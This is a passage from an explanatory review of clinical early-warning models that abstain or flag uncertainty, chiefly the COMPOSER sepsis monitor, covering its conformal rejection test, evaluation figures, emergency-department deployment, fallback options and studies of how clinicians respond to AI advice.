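In tests at hospitals left out of the training data, the full model's AUROC was 0.877. It was 0.873 without the second stage, and 0.872 for a similar model that filled the gaps with averages, so abstaining alone made almost no difference to AUROC. The second stage helped more at low false-positive rates. At a rate of 2%, the full model detected 35.5% of unstable periods, compared with 33% for the next best method.

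However, the model as a whole always gives an answer, using the votes of whichever classifiers have not abstained. For a patient with no measurements, it would return only the constant, which reflects little more than how common instability was in the training data.

*Early prediction of hemodynamic interventions in the intensive care unit* (Rahman, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the Hemodynamic Stability Index, trained on a much larger dataset with 33 inputs. This version abstains entirely unless it has both a heart rate and a systolic blood pressure. It fills most other gaps with averages, because the researchers did not want it to learn from staff's decisions about what to measure. Including information about which values were missing improved its performance, but they left this out for the same reason.

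The index also computes a confidence interval that reflects noisy and missing measurements as well as the limits of the model. It can abstain if this interval overlaps heavily with the threshold between stable and unstable. With a threshold of 15%, it would abstain for an interval from 12% to 18% but not for one from 20% to 60%. The second interval is much wider, but all of it is above the threshold, so staff would respond the same way to any value in it. Like Chow's rule, this one abstains only when the uncertainty could change what staff do.

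On stored records, the index predicted interventions an hour ahead with an AUROC of 0.82, or 0.72 when it had only age, heart rate and blood pressure. It did much worse in step-down units, which treat less severely ill patients, with a PPV of 0.15 compared with 0.53 overall.

It also did badly in neurological units, where staff often use drugs to raise blood pressure deliberately as routine treatment. Elsewhere, the same drugs are a sign of failing circulation. A confidence interval computed from the patient's measurements would probably not reveal that difference, so the index could give a confident result that doesn't apply to these patients.

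## What happened when a sepsis monitor could answer "indeterminate"?

Unlike the Hemodynamic Stability Index, the sepsis model COMPOSER abstains when a patient's data do not resemble a set of stored examples. It was developed at the University of California San Diego, and nurses in two emergency departments have used its alerts in everyday care. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the model and its testing on hospital records. Shashikumar's doctoral dissertation, *Generalizable Models for Prediction of Physiological Decompensation* (2020), presents an earlier version.

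Every hour, COMPOSER takes in eight vital signs, 26 laboratory values and six background variables such as age and length of stay. The data pass through a layer that gives less weight to old measurements, then a test that determines whether the system gives an answer, and finally a network that calculates the risk of sepsis. COMPOSER's developers count an alarm as correct if it comes between four and 48 hours before the onset of sepsis, which they define as the moment when staff first suspected the infection.

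### Discounting old measurements

Like the 52-input monitor, COMPOSER carries old values forward, but it multiplies each one by a weight that depends on its age:

weight = 2 / (1 + exp(α² × δ / 24))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number that training sets separately for each variable. A new measurement has a weight of 1, and the weight falls toward 0 as the measurement ages. Training starts with α = 1, which gives a six-hour-old measurement a weight of 0.88 and a day-old one a weight of 0.54. If training raised α to 3 for heart rate, a six-hour-old reading would have a weight of only 0.19.

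The inputs are standardized, so 0 is the training average, and a value moves toward 0 as it ages. With α = 1, a lactate reading taken yesterday at 2 standard deviations above average counts as 1.1 standard deviations above average today.

The developers wanted the network to take account of how old a measurement is without learning directly from how often staff take measurements, because that differs between hospitals. As a side effect, the weighting makes a patient whom nobody has tested recently look average, so the patient may get a low score. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that a low score based on sparse data can create false confidence, and they want the model to label such cases indeterminate instead.

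### Comparing the patient with stored examples

A small network called the encoder next condenses the inputs into 40 features. COMPOSER stores the features of two equally large reference sets from the training data, one of septic hours and one of non-septic hours. It measures how badly a new case with features h fits a set by

η = −Σⱼ (h · hⱼ) / (‖h‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

where hⱼ are the features of the stored examples. Each term in the sum is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of features point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

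As in other conformal tests, the p-value is the share of stored examples that fit their set at least as badly as the new case. Suppose each set holds 1,000 examples. If 20 of the septic examples fit at least as badly as the 67-year-old woman, her p-value for that set is 0.02. If 120 of the non-septic examples do, her p-value for that set is 0.12. The threshold is 0.05, so she fails the first comparison and passes the second. COMPOSER labels a case indeterminate only if it fails both, so it would not label hers indeterminate.

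If she passes the comparison with the non-septic set, the last network can calculate her risk as a number between 0 and 1. She may still have sepsis, and an alarm sounds if the risk is above 0.561 in intensive care or 0.414 in an emergency department.

Cosine similarity doesn't measure how large the feature values are overall, so features of (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. A case whose features are an extreme version of a familiar pattern can therefore pass the test.

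Adding up the similarities also effectively compares a case with the set's average direction. Suppose half of the stored examples point in one direction and the other half point 80 degrees away. A new case midway between them has a similarity of 0.77 to every example, but each stored example has an average similarity of only 0.59 to the set, so the new case would look more typical than any stored example. A single bell curve has the same problem with the patient at 35°C, but a nearest-neighbor distance does not.

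### Why so many familiar patients fail the test

COMPOSER rejected at least 24.6% of non-septic hours in every ICU group in the 2021 evaluation, including the group from the hospitals that supplied the training data. If the reference sets were random samples of familiar patients, the test would reject no more than about 5% of familiar hours, because a case has to fail both comparisons to be rejected.

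The likely reason is how the developers chose the sets. They tried different limits on missing data and prediction error, and kept only the training examples within them. For example, they could leave out a non-septic patient whom the model had rated as high risk. They then picked the limits that gave the best F2 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV but gives sensitivity more weight.

Ordinary patients are not exchangeable with examples selected in this way, so the formal guarantee does not apply to them. The stored examples also come from the encoder's training data, which tends to make new patients look less typical by comparison. The earlier version in Shashikumar's dissertation had a single reference set and a threshold of 0.10. Using two sets let the developers control rejection of septic and non-septic cases separately.

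"Indeterminate" means roughly that a patient's record is unlike the fairly complete records on which this model did well. That may be more useful to a hospital than a test of unfamiliarity alone, because the model can still predict well for a patient who looks unusual. But the label covers unfamiliar patients, ambiguous ones and ordinary ones with too few blood tests, and these call for different responses.

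*Making AI Algorithms Safer*, by COMPOSER's developers, compares the test to a circuit breaker that cuts the power when someone plugs a 100-volt appliance into a 220-volt socket. The comparison makes the rejected cases sound rarer and more abnormal than they are. The test rejected a quarter of all hours, so most rejections probably had much more ordinary causes than a mismatch of that kind.

### The 2021 evaluation

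Shashikumar and colleagues used the records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at two US health systems, UC San Diego Health and Emory. They trained the model on more than 92,000 stays in San Diego and evaluated it on the other patients. The later San Diego groups in the table cover August 2019 to February 2020, just before the pandemic, so they don't show how the model would handle a new disease.

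| Test group | Patients | Developed sepsis | AUROC | PPV | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego ICUs | 3,406 | 22.5% | 0.953 | 38.0% | 0.031 |
| San Diego ICUs, later | 3,596 | 20.4% | 0.952 | 35.5% | 0.029 |
| Emory ICUs | 45,812 | 17.3% | 0.925 | 24.3% | 0.043 |
| San Diego emergency | 19,807 | 8.2% | 0.945 | 20.1% | 0.042 |
| San Diego emergency, later | 19,945 | 9.0% | 0.940 | 20.8% | 0.047 |
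| Emory emergency | 330,299 | 4.4% | 0.938 | 13.4% | 0.038 |

The AUROC fell by 0.028 from the San Diego ICUs to the Emory ICUs, slightly less than the average drop of 0.037 for ICU models at new hospitals. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the COMPOSER team calculated AUROC under an alarm rule that silences the model for six hours after each alarm. The PPV fell much more, partly because septic hours were less common at Emory.

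In the ICU groups, COMPOSER labelled 24.6–27.8% of non-septic hours and 12.4–13.9% of septic hours indeterminate. In the emergency departments, the rates were 13.6–16.1% for non-septic hours and 6.5–9.9% for septic hours. Hourly monitoring of a 20-bed ICU produces 480 predictions a day, and about 120 would be indeterminate. The developers had already excluded patients who had no heart rate or blood pressure recorded before the first prediction, and those patients would have been obvious candidates for an indeterminate result.

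One rejected hour may do little harm if the model gives a score an hour later. Across the groups, a median of 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic hours rejected. At that rate, about 87 of the 7,913 septic patients in the Emory ICUs would never have received a usable score in time. COMPOSER raised at least one timely alarm for 91–92% of septic ICU patients, so most of the patients it missed probably received scores that were too low rather than having every hour rejected.

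Some of the false alarms may have been useful. About half concerned patients who, within 72 hours, met at least one of six conditions, such as needing a ventilator or having a suspected infection without organ failure. But many ICU patients meet one of these conditions, so random alarms would also have picked out such patients fairly often.

### How much did abstaining contribute?

At the Emory ICUs, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network. In a 20-bed unit, this would be about 21 false alarms a day instead of 142. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to labeling unusual cases indeterminate.

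The comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention, because the plain network lacked both the weighted inputs and the conformal test. It had the same number of inputs as COMPOSER, which probably means it received the time since each measurement directly. Shashikumar's dissertation reports that such information could significantly reduce performance when a network trained in intensive care was used in an emergency department, and that weighted inputs lessened the loss. The plain network may therefore have done badly at Emory because of how it received this timing information, rather than because it could not abstain.

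Training may have differed too. The earlier version of COMPOSER used adversarial domain adaptation, in which a second network learns to predict which hospital a patient comes from, and the encoder learns to produce features that make this prediction difficult. This requires patient records from the new hospital, but not the patients' outcomes. The 2021 article does not describe this step, but its training settings include a "domain classifier" and a "target dataset". If the developers used Emory records in this way, Emory was not entirely new to the model.

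The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much abstention could have reduced false alarms. COMPOSER raised 0.253 fewer false alarms per patient-hour than the plain network and rejected about a quarter of the hours. Abstention could explain the whole difference only if the plain network had raised a false alarm in more than nine out of ten rejected hours. If false alarms had been equally common in rejected and accepted hours, abstaining would have reduced the plain network's rate only to about 0.22 per patient-hour. The reduction could be even smaller, because patients with few measurements often get low scores and would not have set off an alarm anyway.

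The published accuracy also seems to cover only the hours for which COMPOSER gave an answer. The test groups add up to 4.9 million patient-hours, but the abstract gives a total of more than 6 million, and the difference matches the share of rejected hours. At the Emory ICUs, COMPOSER flagged 78.9% of septic hours. If that figure excludes rejected hours, the model flagged only about 68% of all septic hours. The plain network could not leave out difficult hours.

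The PPVs are hard to reconcile with the large drop in false alarms. At the Emory ICUs, the PPV was 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the plain network, so a nurse responding to an alarm would have found sepsis about equally often with either model. If the plain network raised 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and had a PPV of 23.0%, it would also have raised 0.088 correct alarms per patient-hour, which is more than was possible when only 3% of the hours were septic. The two measures must therefore count alarms differently, perhaps with and without the six-hour silence. Shashikumar and colleagues also report specificity, which suggests a smaller but still large improvement. The share of non-septic hours wrongly flagged fell from 33.0% to 9.3%, or by 72%.

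In the San Diego ICUs, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than a commercial sepsis model from Epic, but the two models are different, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of abstention either. The main article doesn't report results for COMPOSER with the conformal test switched off. Researchers could compare COMPOSER with and without the test on stored records, since the risk network can score rejected hours too. They would only need to count how many of those scores would have set off correct alarms and how many false ones.

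### The alert in two emergency departments

On December 7, 2022, UC San Diego Health started showing nurses COMPOSER's alerts in its two emergency departments, which together treat about 100,000 patients a year. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, compared septic patients from the 23 months before the launch with those from the five months after. Before the launch, physicians reviewed the model's output in real time while nurses could not see it, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. The deployed version also used patients' other illnesses and medications, so the rejection rates from 2021 may not apply to it.

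The software calculated a score every hour. If the score was above the threshold, an alert listing the main reasons for the score appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. The nurse could answer that infection was not suspected, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that a physician would be told immediately. The first answer silenced the alert for 8 hours, and the other two silenced it for 12. The article doesn't mention a message for indeterminate cases, so nurses may have been unable to tell them from low-risk patients.

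The study included 6,217 patients who met the criteria for sepsis within 12 hours of arriving, 5,065 of them before the launch and 1,152 after it. The researchers estimated what would have happened without the alert by fitting a statistical model to the monthly results from before the launch and projecting it forward. The model adjusted for age, sex, severity, other illnesses, COVID-19, patient numbers, season and trends over time.

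| Outcome | Before | Expected without the alert (95% interval) | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% (9.8–13.0%) | 9.5% |
| Received all recommended early sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% (45.5–51.0%) | 53.4% |
| Average change in organ failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 (3.6–3.8) | 3.56 |
| Transferred to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% (30.7–34.2%) | 31.8% |

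Observed mortality was 1.9 percentage points below the expected rate, or 22 fewer deaths over five months. More than half of this difference comes from the projection that mortality would have risen. The actual fall, from 10.3% to 9.5%, corresponds to about nine fewer deaths and could easily be due to chance.

Some adjustment was reasonable because the alert period ran from December to April, and septic patients tend to do worse in winter. But the earlier data included only two winters, the first incomplete and both during the pandemic, so the projection was based on little information about ordinary winters. The study was not randomized and did not include a comparable emergency department without the alert during the same months.

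The number of alerts raises another doubt. The nurses received an average of 235 a month, or about 1,120 during the period. If only 20% were correct, as in the 2021 evaluation, about 225 septic patients received a correct alert. At the expected mortality, about 26 of them would have died, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to save 22 lives. The PPV in practice may have been higher, the patients with alerts may have been sicker than average, or the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general. In the last case, some of the benefit would not have come from the model's predictions.

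Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. According to EMS1, a news site for emergency medical services, this was the hospital in Hillcrest, and the other was Jacobs Medical Center in La Jolla. Hillcrest is a "safety net" hospital, which treats many patients with little access to care elsewhere, while Jacobs takes the most complex cases. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that the patients at Jacobs may have had other illnesses that limited what early treatment could achieve. They also note that staff may have changed their behavior because they knew researchers were observing them. But a significant result at only one site does not prove that the effects differed, especially with so few deaths.

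Earlier treatment could plausibly explain any real benefit. The share of patients who received all the recommended care rose at both hospitals, and Boussina and colleagues found that patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a physician. For an 80-year-old man with typical values, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose that response and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "no infection suspected". However, nurses would naturally notify a physician about the patients who looked most clearly infected, and those patients might have been treated sooner even without an alert.

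The study could not show whether abstention helped. COMPOSER abstains mainly to spare patients without sepsis from false alarms, but the researchers followed only patients with sepsis. They did not measure unnecessary antibiotics or tests in patients without it, and the main article does not report how many cases were indeterminate. For a patient with sepsis, the only direct effect of abstention is to delay or prevent a warning. It could still help indirectly if fewer false alarms made nurses take the remaining alerts more seriously. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without giving an answer, which fits that idea, but the study did not compare COMPOSER with a version that never abstained.

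### Trials and uses since then

After the 2021 article, Physician's Weekly reported plans for real-time clinical trials of COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues called for randomized trials at several hospitals, but no randomized trial of the alert appears to have been published by late 2026.

Later studies have used COMPOSER for other purposes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, an extension for uncertain predictions in the same two emergency departments. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) used the COMPOSER score to sort patients with suspected sepsis into "probable" and "possible" cases. The researchers calculated the score when clinicians already suspected sepsis, so the study did not test whether an alert could warn them earlier.

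UC San Diego Health (2026) announced in June that San Diego researchers had completed a randomized trial of sepsis care. The trial tested a system that uses language models to assess the care of patients with severe sepsis and gives emergency staff rapid feedback on their performance. Any improvement would therefore be evidence for the feedback, not for COMPOSER's alert or its abstentions.

All of these studies took place in emergency departments or used the score only for research. The ICU results still come entirely from records, although COMPOSER abstained far more often there. In the later San Diego groups, the median alarm came 12.2 hours before the antibiotic order in the ICU, but only 2.1 hours before it in the emergency department. An ICU nurse might therefore receive an alert half a day before anyone would normally start treatment, when there may be little at the bedside to confirm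 it. Results from emergency departments cannot show how staff would respond to such early warnings or whether patients would benefit.

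## What should happen to the cases a model rejects?

At COMPOSER's rejection rate, about 120 of the 480 daily predictions in a 20-bed ICU would be indeterminate. If ten nurses look after two patients each, each nurse would get a flag about every two hours, or six in a 12-hour shift. The two emergency departments that Boussina and colleagues studied produced 1.65 sepsis alerts per nurse per month, so an ICU nurse would get more flags in one shift than an emergency nurse got alerts in three months.

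Only roughly two of the 120 flagged hours would come from a patient about to develop sepsis, because about 3% of hours at the Emory ICUs were septic and COMPOSER rejected septic hours about half as often as others. With the invented penalties from the Chow's rule example, a review is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4%. The average risk among flagged hours is below 2%, so reviewing all of them would take more time than it saved.

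Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it is "not readily obvious" how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest sorting the cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that each group can have its own response. Their only example of a response is ordering more laboratory tests, and they did not test the scheme. A hospital might fill it in like this:

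| | Little data missing | Much data missing |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk score | Record the flag, interrupt nobody | Add the missing tests to the next routine blood draw |
| High risk score | Ask a clinician to review | Order the missing tests now |

The scheme is weak because it relies on the score that the conformal test has just rejected. If the two-year-old has a complete record and the model gives a risk of 3%, the child is put in the group for which no one is interrupted. Simple checks on age and on implausible changes in a signal should therefore run first. The software could also send one message per patient instead of one per hour. If the 120 flags came from 15 patients, each flagged for eight hours in a row, the nurses would receive 15 messages.

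### Saying nothing

The simplest response is to display nothing and continue usual care. The San Diego emergency departments apparently did this with indeterminate results, but the researchers did not compare this approach with any other.

Giving no alert for a rejected case is harmless only if staff keep checking the patient as they would without the monitor. A nurse who expects an alert for every septic patient may be reassured when none comes. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest that a central team could watch the output as an extra check while standard care continues unchanged.

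An explicit "no prediction" message has risks too. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with clinicians in which false negatives increased when a tool deferred on some cases, even though the instructions included a question to check that participants understood what a deferral meant.

### Asking for a missing measurement

If the model rejects a case because the patient has had few tests, the obvious response is to order another. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes SepsisLab, a prototype that recommends which test to order. The researchers first interviewed six clinicians who had used Epic's sepsis model. The clinicians did not find it very useful, and the researchers concluded that clinicians needed help with earlier steps, such as gathering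 data, more than they needed a final risk score.

SepsisLab predicts sepsis four hours ahead. It assumes that each missing laboratory value follows a bell curve, draws many sets of plausible values at random, and runs the model on each set. The spread of the predicted risks shows how much the prediction depends on the missing values. For each missing test, it tries 500 possible results and calculates how much the spread would shrink on average if the result were known. It then recommends the five tests that would reduce the spread most.

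Suppose the 67-year-old woman has had neither a lactate test nor a white cell count, and her simulated risks have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If a lactate result would cut this to 5 points on average and a white cell count would cut it to 10, SepsisLab ranks lactate first. A doctor can also select several tests on the screen and see how much they would narrow the range together before ordering any.

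The researchers tested the algorithm on stored Boston records. When they deleted all the laboratory results, to imitate a patient who has just arrived, the model's AUROC was 0.79. Restoring only the 9.6% of results that the algorithm selected raised it to 0.89, close to the 0.90 achieved with all of them. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the method in more technical detail in *SepsisLab* and test it on records from Boston, Amsterdam and Ohio. They found that missing values accounted for most of the uncertainty early in a hospital stay, when a recommendation would be most useful.

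On stored data, however, the algorithm gets each result immediately, and only for tests that a doctor had ordered. At the bedside, someone has to draw the blood and wait for the result, which takes at least eight hours for a blood culture. The same six clinicians responded well to the prototype, but they tried it on ten stored cases, not on their own patients.

SepsisLab also deals mainly with ambiguous cases. It recommends more tests when the predicted risk has high entropy, meaning it is near 50%, so a score of 3% for the two-year-old would not trigger a recommendation. The plausible values are also less trustworthy for an unfamiliar patient, because the software learned what is plausible from other patients.

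### Asking a clinician to review

A clinician reviewing a case can consider information missing from the record, but the review takes time. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), ICU clinicians predicted whether patients would die, then saw and assessed an AI agent's prediction. The median time was 3.4 minutes for their own prediction and 1.2 minutes for the assessment. At that pace, 120 full reviews a day would take about nine hours, and the assessments alone would take 2.4 hours.

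The clinicians also tended to be wrong about the same patients as the agent. The agent wrongly predicted whether 33 patients would die within 90 days, and for 20 of those patients at least two of the three clinicians were wrong too. These were not rejected cases, because the agent had not abstained on them, and the researchers had deliberately included many that it got wrong. Still, the overlap suggests that a clinician who is handed a hard case will often get it wrong.

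A review is probably more useful if the flag points to something specific. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested alerts of this kind on the records of 4,486 patients who had had heart surgery. Their software looks for unusual treatment decisions, not unusual patients. For every common drug and laboratory test, a model estimates how likely doctors are to order it for a patient in a given condition. The anomaly score of a decision is

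anomaly = 1 − P(decision | patient's condition)

The software scores how unusual a treatment decision is. If 95% of similar patients would receive potassium and this one does not, the omission scores 0.95. The software calculates the score from the patient's condition on the morning before the decision and again on the morning after, then uses the lower result, so an alert appears only if the decision still looks unusual a day later. A similar rule could remove novelty flags that disappear by the next hour.

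Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, judged 222 of these alerts. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three thought so.

| Type of alert | Alerts | Useful | Useful among the strongest alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 101 | 66% | 73% |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 66 | 49% | 53% |
| Drug not given | 55 | 40% | 50% |
| All | 222 | 55% | 66% |

Only 25% of the weakest alerts were useful. One useful alert was for a patient whose thyroid hormone order had run out after a week because the hospital stay was longer than planned, and nobody had renewed it. In another case, the software recommended heparin, which prevents clots, for a patient returning to surgery because of persistent bleeding. The bleeding was recorded only in the doctors' written notes, which the software did not read.

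These ratings may be higher than they would be on a ward, because the researchers favored strong alerts when they chose the sample. The physicians also read the cases outside their normal work, without interruptions or dozens of other alerts. Even so, two physicians in the same group agreed on the usefulness of only 59% to 80% of alerts. The method also needs records of similar patients. Without them, the model cannot reliably estimate what doctors would usually do and may flag reasonable care.

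### Calling a second model

A second model is most likely to help if it uses information that the first one lacks. COMPOSER-LLM, the extension described in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, reads the kind of notes that would have explained the heparin decision. A COMPOSER score above 0.75 triggers an alert directly. Cases scoring between 0.5 and 0.75, which often lead to false alarms, go to Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model running in the hospital's own cloud system.

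The language model only searches the notes for about 50 signs, such as fever or a suspected bacterial infection. It checks for each sign three times and keeps the majority answer. A separate formula then uses these signs to rank sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. When the researchers instead asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, sensitivity on stored records was 34.4%, compared with 72.1% for the full method.

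In May and June 2024, COMPOSER-LLM ran on live records in the two San Diego emergency departments, but nurses did not see its alerts. The analysis covered 754 visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. PPV rose from 25.1% with COMPOSER alone to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. Both systems detected about 98 of the septic patients, but COMPOSER-LLM raised roughly 70 false alarms instead of 290. The hospital needed to call the language model only about ten times a day.

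The rule for counting alarms favored the new system. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions, while an alert for any other patient counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient who didn't have it, an alert could go off without counting as a false alarm, so nurses would probably see a PPV below 58.2%. A simpler version, which used the notes to assess sepsis without ranking it against other conditions, reached 36.3%. Part of the difference may come from the counting rule and part from a real benefit of considering other diagnoses.

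The sensitivity figure also covers only patients whose COMPOSER score exceeded 0.5 at least once, so septic patients whose scores stayed low throughout their visit do not count as missed. However, some false alarms may have been useful. Two physicians from the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection in 31.

COMPOSER-LLM uses its language model for patients whose risk scores are ambiguous. COMPOSER's conformal test rejects unfamiliar records in a separate step, and the study did not test whether the language model could help with these indeterminate cases. It might help with some of them, for example if the notes show that a child is waiting for a transfer. But a patient who has just arrived and has few test results will often have few notes as well.

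A second model trained on the same measurements from the same hospital is a less promising fallback, because it may well give the same wrong answer for an unfamiliar patient, as all the members of a deep ensemble can.

### Returning to a standard score

When a monitor abstains, it could instead display one of the simple scores that hospitals used long before machine learning. The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), the standard in England's public hospitals, adds up points for abnormal vital signs for a total between 0 and 20. As *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* explains, a total of 7 or more requires an urgent review by a senior clinician. The score therefore comes with an agreed response, which an indeterminate label lacks.

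NEWS2 is based on expert opinion, so it does not depend on how closely a patient resembles a set of training records. It can also be used when measurements are missing. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* quotes Royal College of Physicians guidance that an incomplete score "should still be calculated and documented as incomplete". The label matters because a missing measurement adds no points, so an incomplete total can be too low but never too high.

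NEWS2, the standard score, has its own limitations. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that it produces many false positives. The score also leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. It is designed for adults, so it would add points for the two-year-old's normal heart rate. A faulty sensor distorts the score as well as the model's output. Falling back on NEWS2 makes most sense for an adult whose vital signs are reliable but whose record looks unfamiliar for some other reason, such as another hospital's way of recording laboratory values.

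No published study appears to have tested a monitor that switches to a standard score, such as NEWS2, when it abstains. Researchers usually include these scores only for comparison. The cardiac arrest study, for instance, compares its model with seven of them. A test on stored records would be fairly easy, since researchers could calculate NEWS2 for the rejected hours and count the deteriorations it detects and the false alarms it adds.

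The fixed alarm limits on ordinary bedside monitors are an even simpler fallback. They work whether or not the model makes a prediction, as long as the hospital has not loosened them because it relies on the model.

### Falling back on usual treatment

When a model recommends treatments instead of predicting risks, the natural fallback is what doctors usually do. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) presents ConformalDQN, which recommends ventilator settings from 343 combinations of breath size, oxygen concentration and the pressure that remains in the lungs after each breath out.

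One part of the model estimates the value Q of each combination, which reflects the patient's chance of surviving 90 days and changes in their condition along the way. Another estimates the probability P that a clinician would choose that combination. The model then picks the combination with the highest Q among those with

P(combination | patient) ≥ 1 − τ

The researchers used conformal prediction to set τ so that the clinician's actual choice would meet the condition about 85% of the time. Suppose 1 − τ is 2%. Setting A has a probability of 10% and a value of 0.60, setting B has 4% and 0.65, and setting C has 0.5% and 0.90. The model recommends B because it has the higher value of the two settings with probabilities above 2%. It excludes C because a high value for a rarely used setting may rest on very few patients.

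If no combination meets the condition, however, the model ignores the condition and picks the combination with the highest value among all 343, rather than returning to usual care. It could then pick C. This happens just when the model has found no setting that clinicians would commonly use for such a patient. Leaving the ventilator unchanged and calling a clinician would be more cautious, but the study did not test that rule.

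Eghbali and colleagues estimate from stored Boston records that 83.9% of patients would survive for 90 days with the model's settings, compared with 74.9% under clinicians' actual treatment, but no patient received the recommended settings. They also tested the model on patients with at least one starting measurement in the top or bottom 1%. Its average outcome estimates for these patients stayed below 1, the highest possible outcome, while a version without the conformal step gave averages above 1. The model was less overoptimistic about unusual patients, but this doesn't show that its recommendations for them were safe.

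Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, warn that estimates from stored data can fail to distinguish obviously good sepsis treatment from obviously bad treatment. Their own system chooses every hour among nine combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It gives each combination a preference score:

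preference = β × value + (1 − β) × P(clinician's choice) − λ × uncertainty

The value is rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty comes from disagreement among 25 models trained on different samples of patients. Suppose treatment A has a value of 0.5, a probability of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.4, while B has 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 1 and λ = 0, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.3, so the system ranks A first. Setting both β and λ to 0.5 changes the scores to 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B, so B ranks first.

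Users choose β and λ, so the system does not automatically give more weight to usual practice when a patient is unfamiliar. But the uncertainty penalty does vary between patients. The models' predictions differed more for patients who died, and the differences grew as death approached, so the penalty most influences recommendations for the sickest patients. The researchers demonstrated the system only on stored records and do not claim that it would improve survival.

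Both systems also have to estimate what clinicians usually do, and they learn this from the same records they use for everything else. The estimate is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar patients, and for the two-year-old it might be the usual treatment for a small adult.

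## How do clinicians respond when a system abstains or shows doubt?

When a system cannot even estimate what doctors usually do for a patient, the decision returns to a doctor. Evaluations on stored records generally assume that the doctor then decides as well as if no AI had been involved. Experiments with clinicians suggest that this is too optimistic, but they used written cases or a mannequin. The evidence from real hospital departments concerns ordinary alerts and advice, not abstentions.

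### Intensive care doctors as the last check

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ICU room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed doses that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up. These doses were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two. Nothing marked the unsafe doses, so the experiment measured how often doctors catch bad advice that a system should have withheld.

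The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, and 29% of the safe ones. They asked for a second opinion on another 9% of the unsafe recommendations, which left about six of the 76 that nobody stopped or questioned. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a fallback that hands cases to junior staff needs a senior colleague available.

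Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when a recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations on it or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse argued for letting the recommendation go ahead, and two physicians, both junior, gave in.

The 83% is probably higher than a real unit would achieve, because the doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and a third of the recommendations were unsafe, which likely kept the clinicians alert.

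Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a real model and harder cases. They asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose treatments for up to six written sepsis cases from a grid of fluid and drug options. Five sepsis experts had rated the options beforehand. Always following the model's top recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without AI and 56.3% with the recommendation on screen. The gain was not statistically significant, but physicians who saw the poor advice clearly did better than if they had always followed it.

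Many of the clinicians adapted the advice. When the advice was poor, those who chose an option next to the recommended one on the grid did much better than those who chose one further away. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. Withholding this model's poor advice might therefore have removed a useful prompt. This may apply only to decisions that allow a middle course, such as how much fluid to give, and not to yes-or-no decisions such as whether to start an antibiotic.

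### Telling clinicians that the model defers

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested the second kind of decision. Its 259 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from nine US states who care for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each written case, they decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive lung disease.

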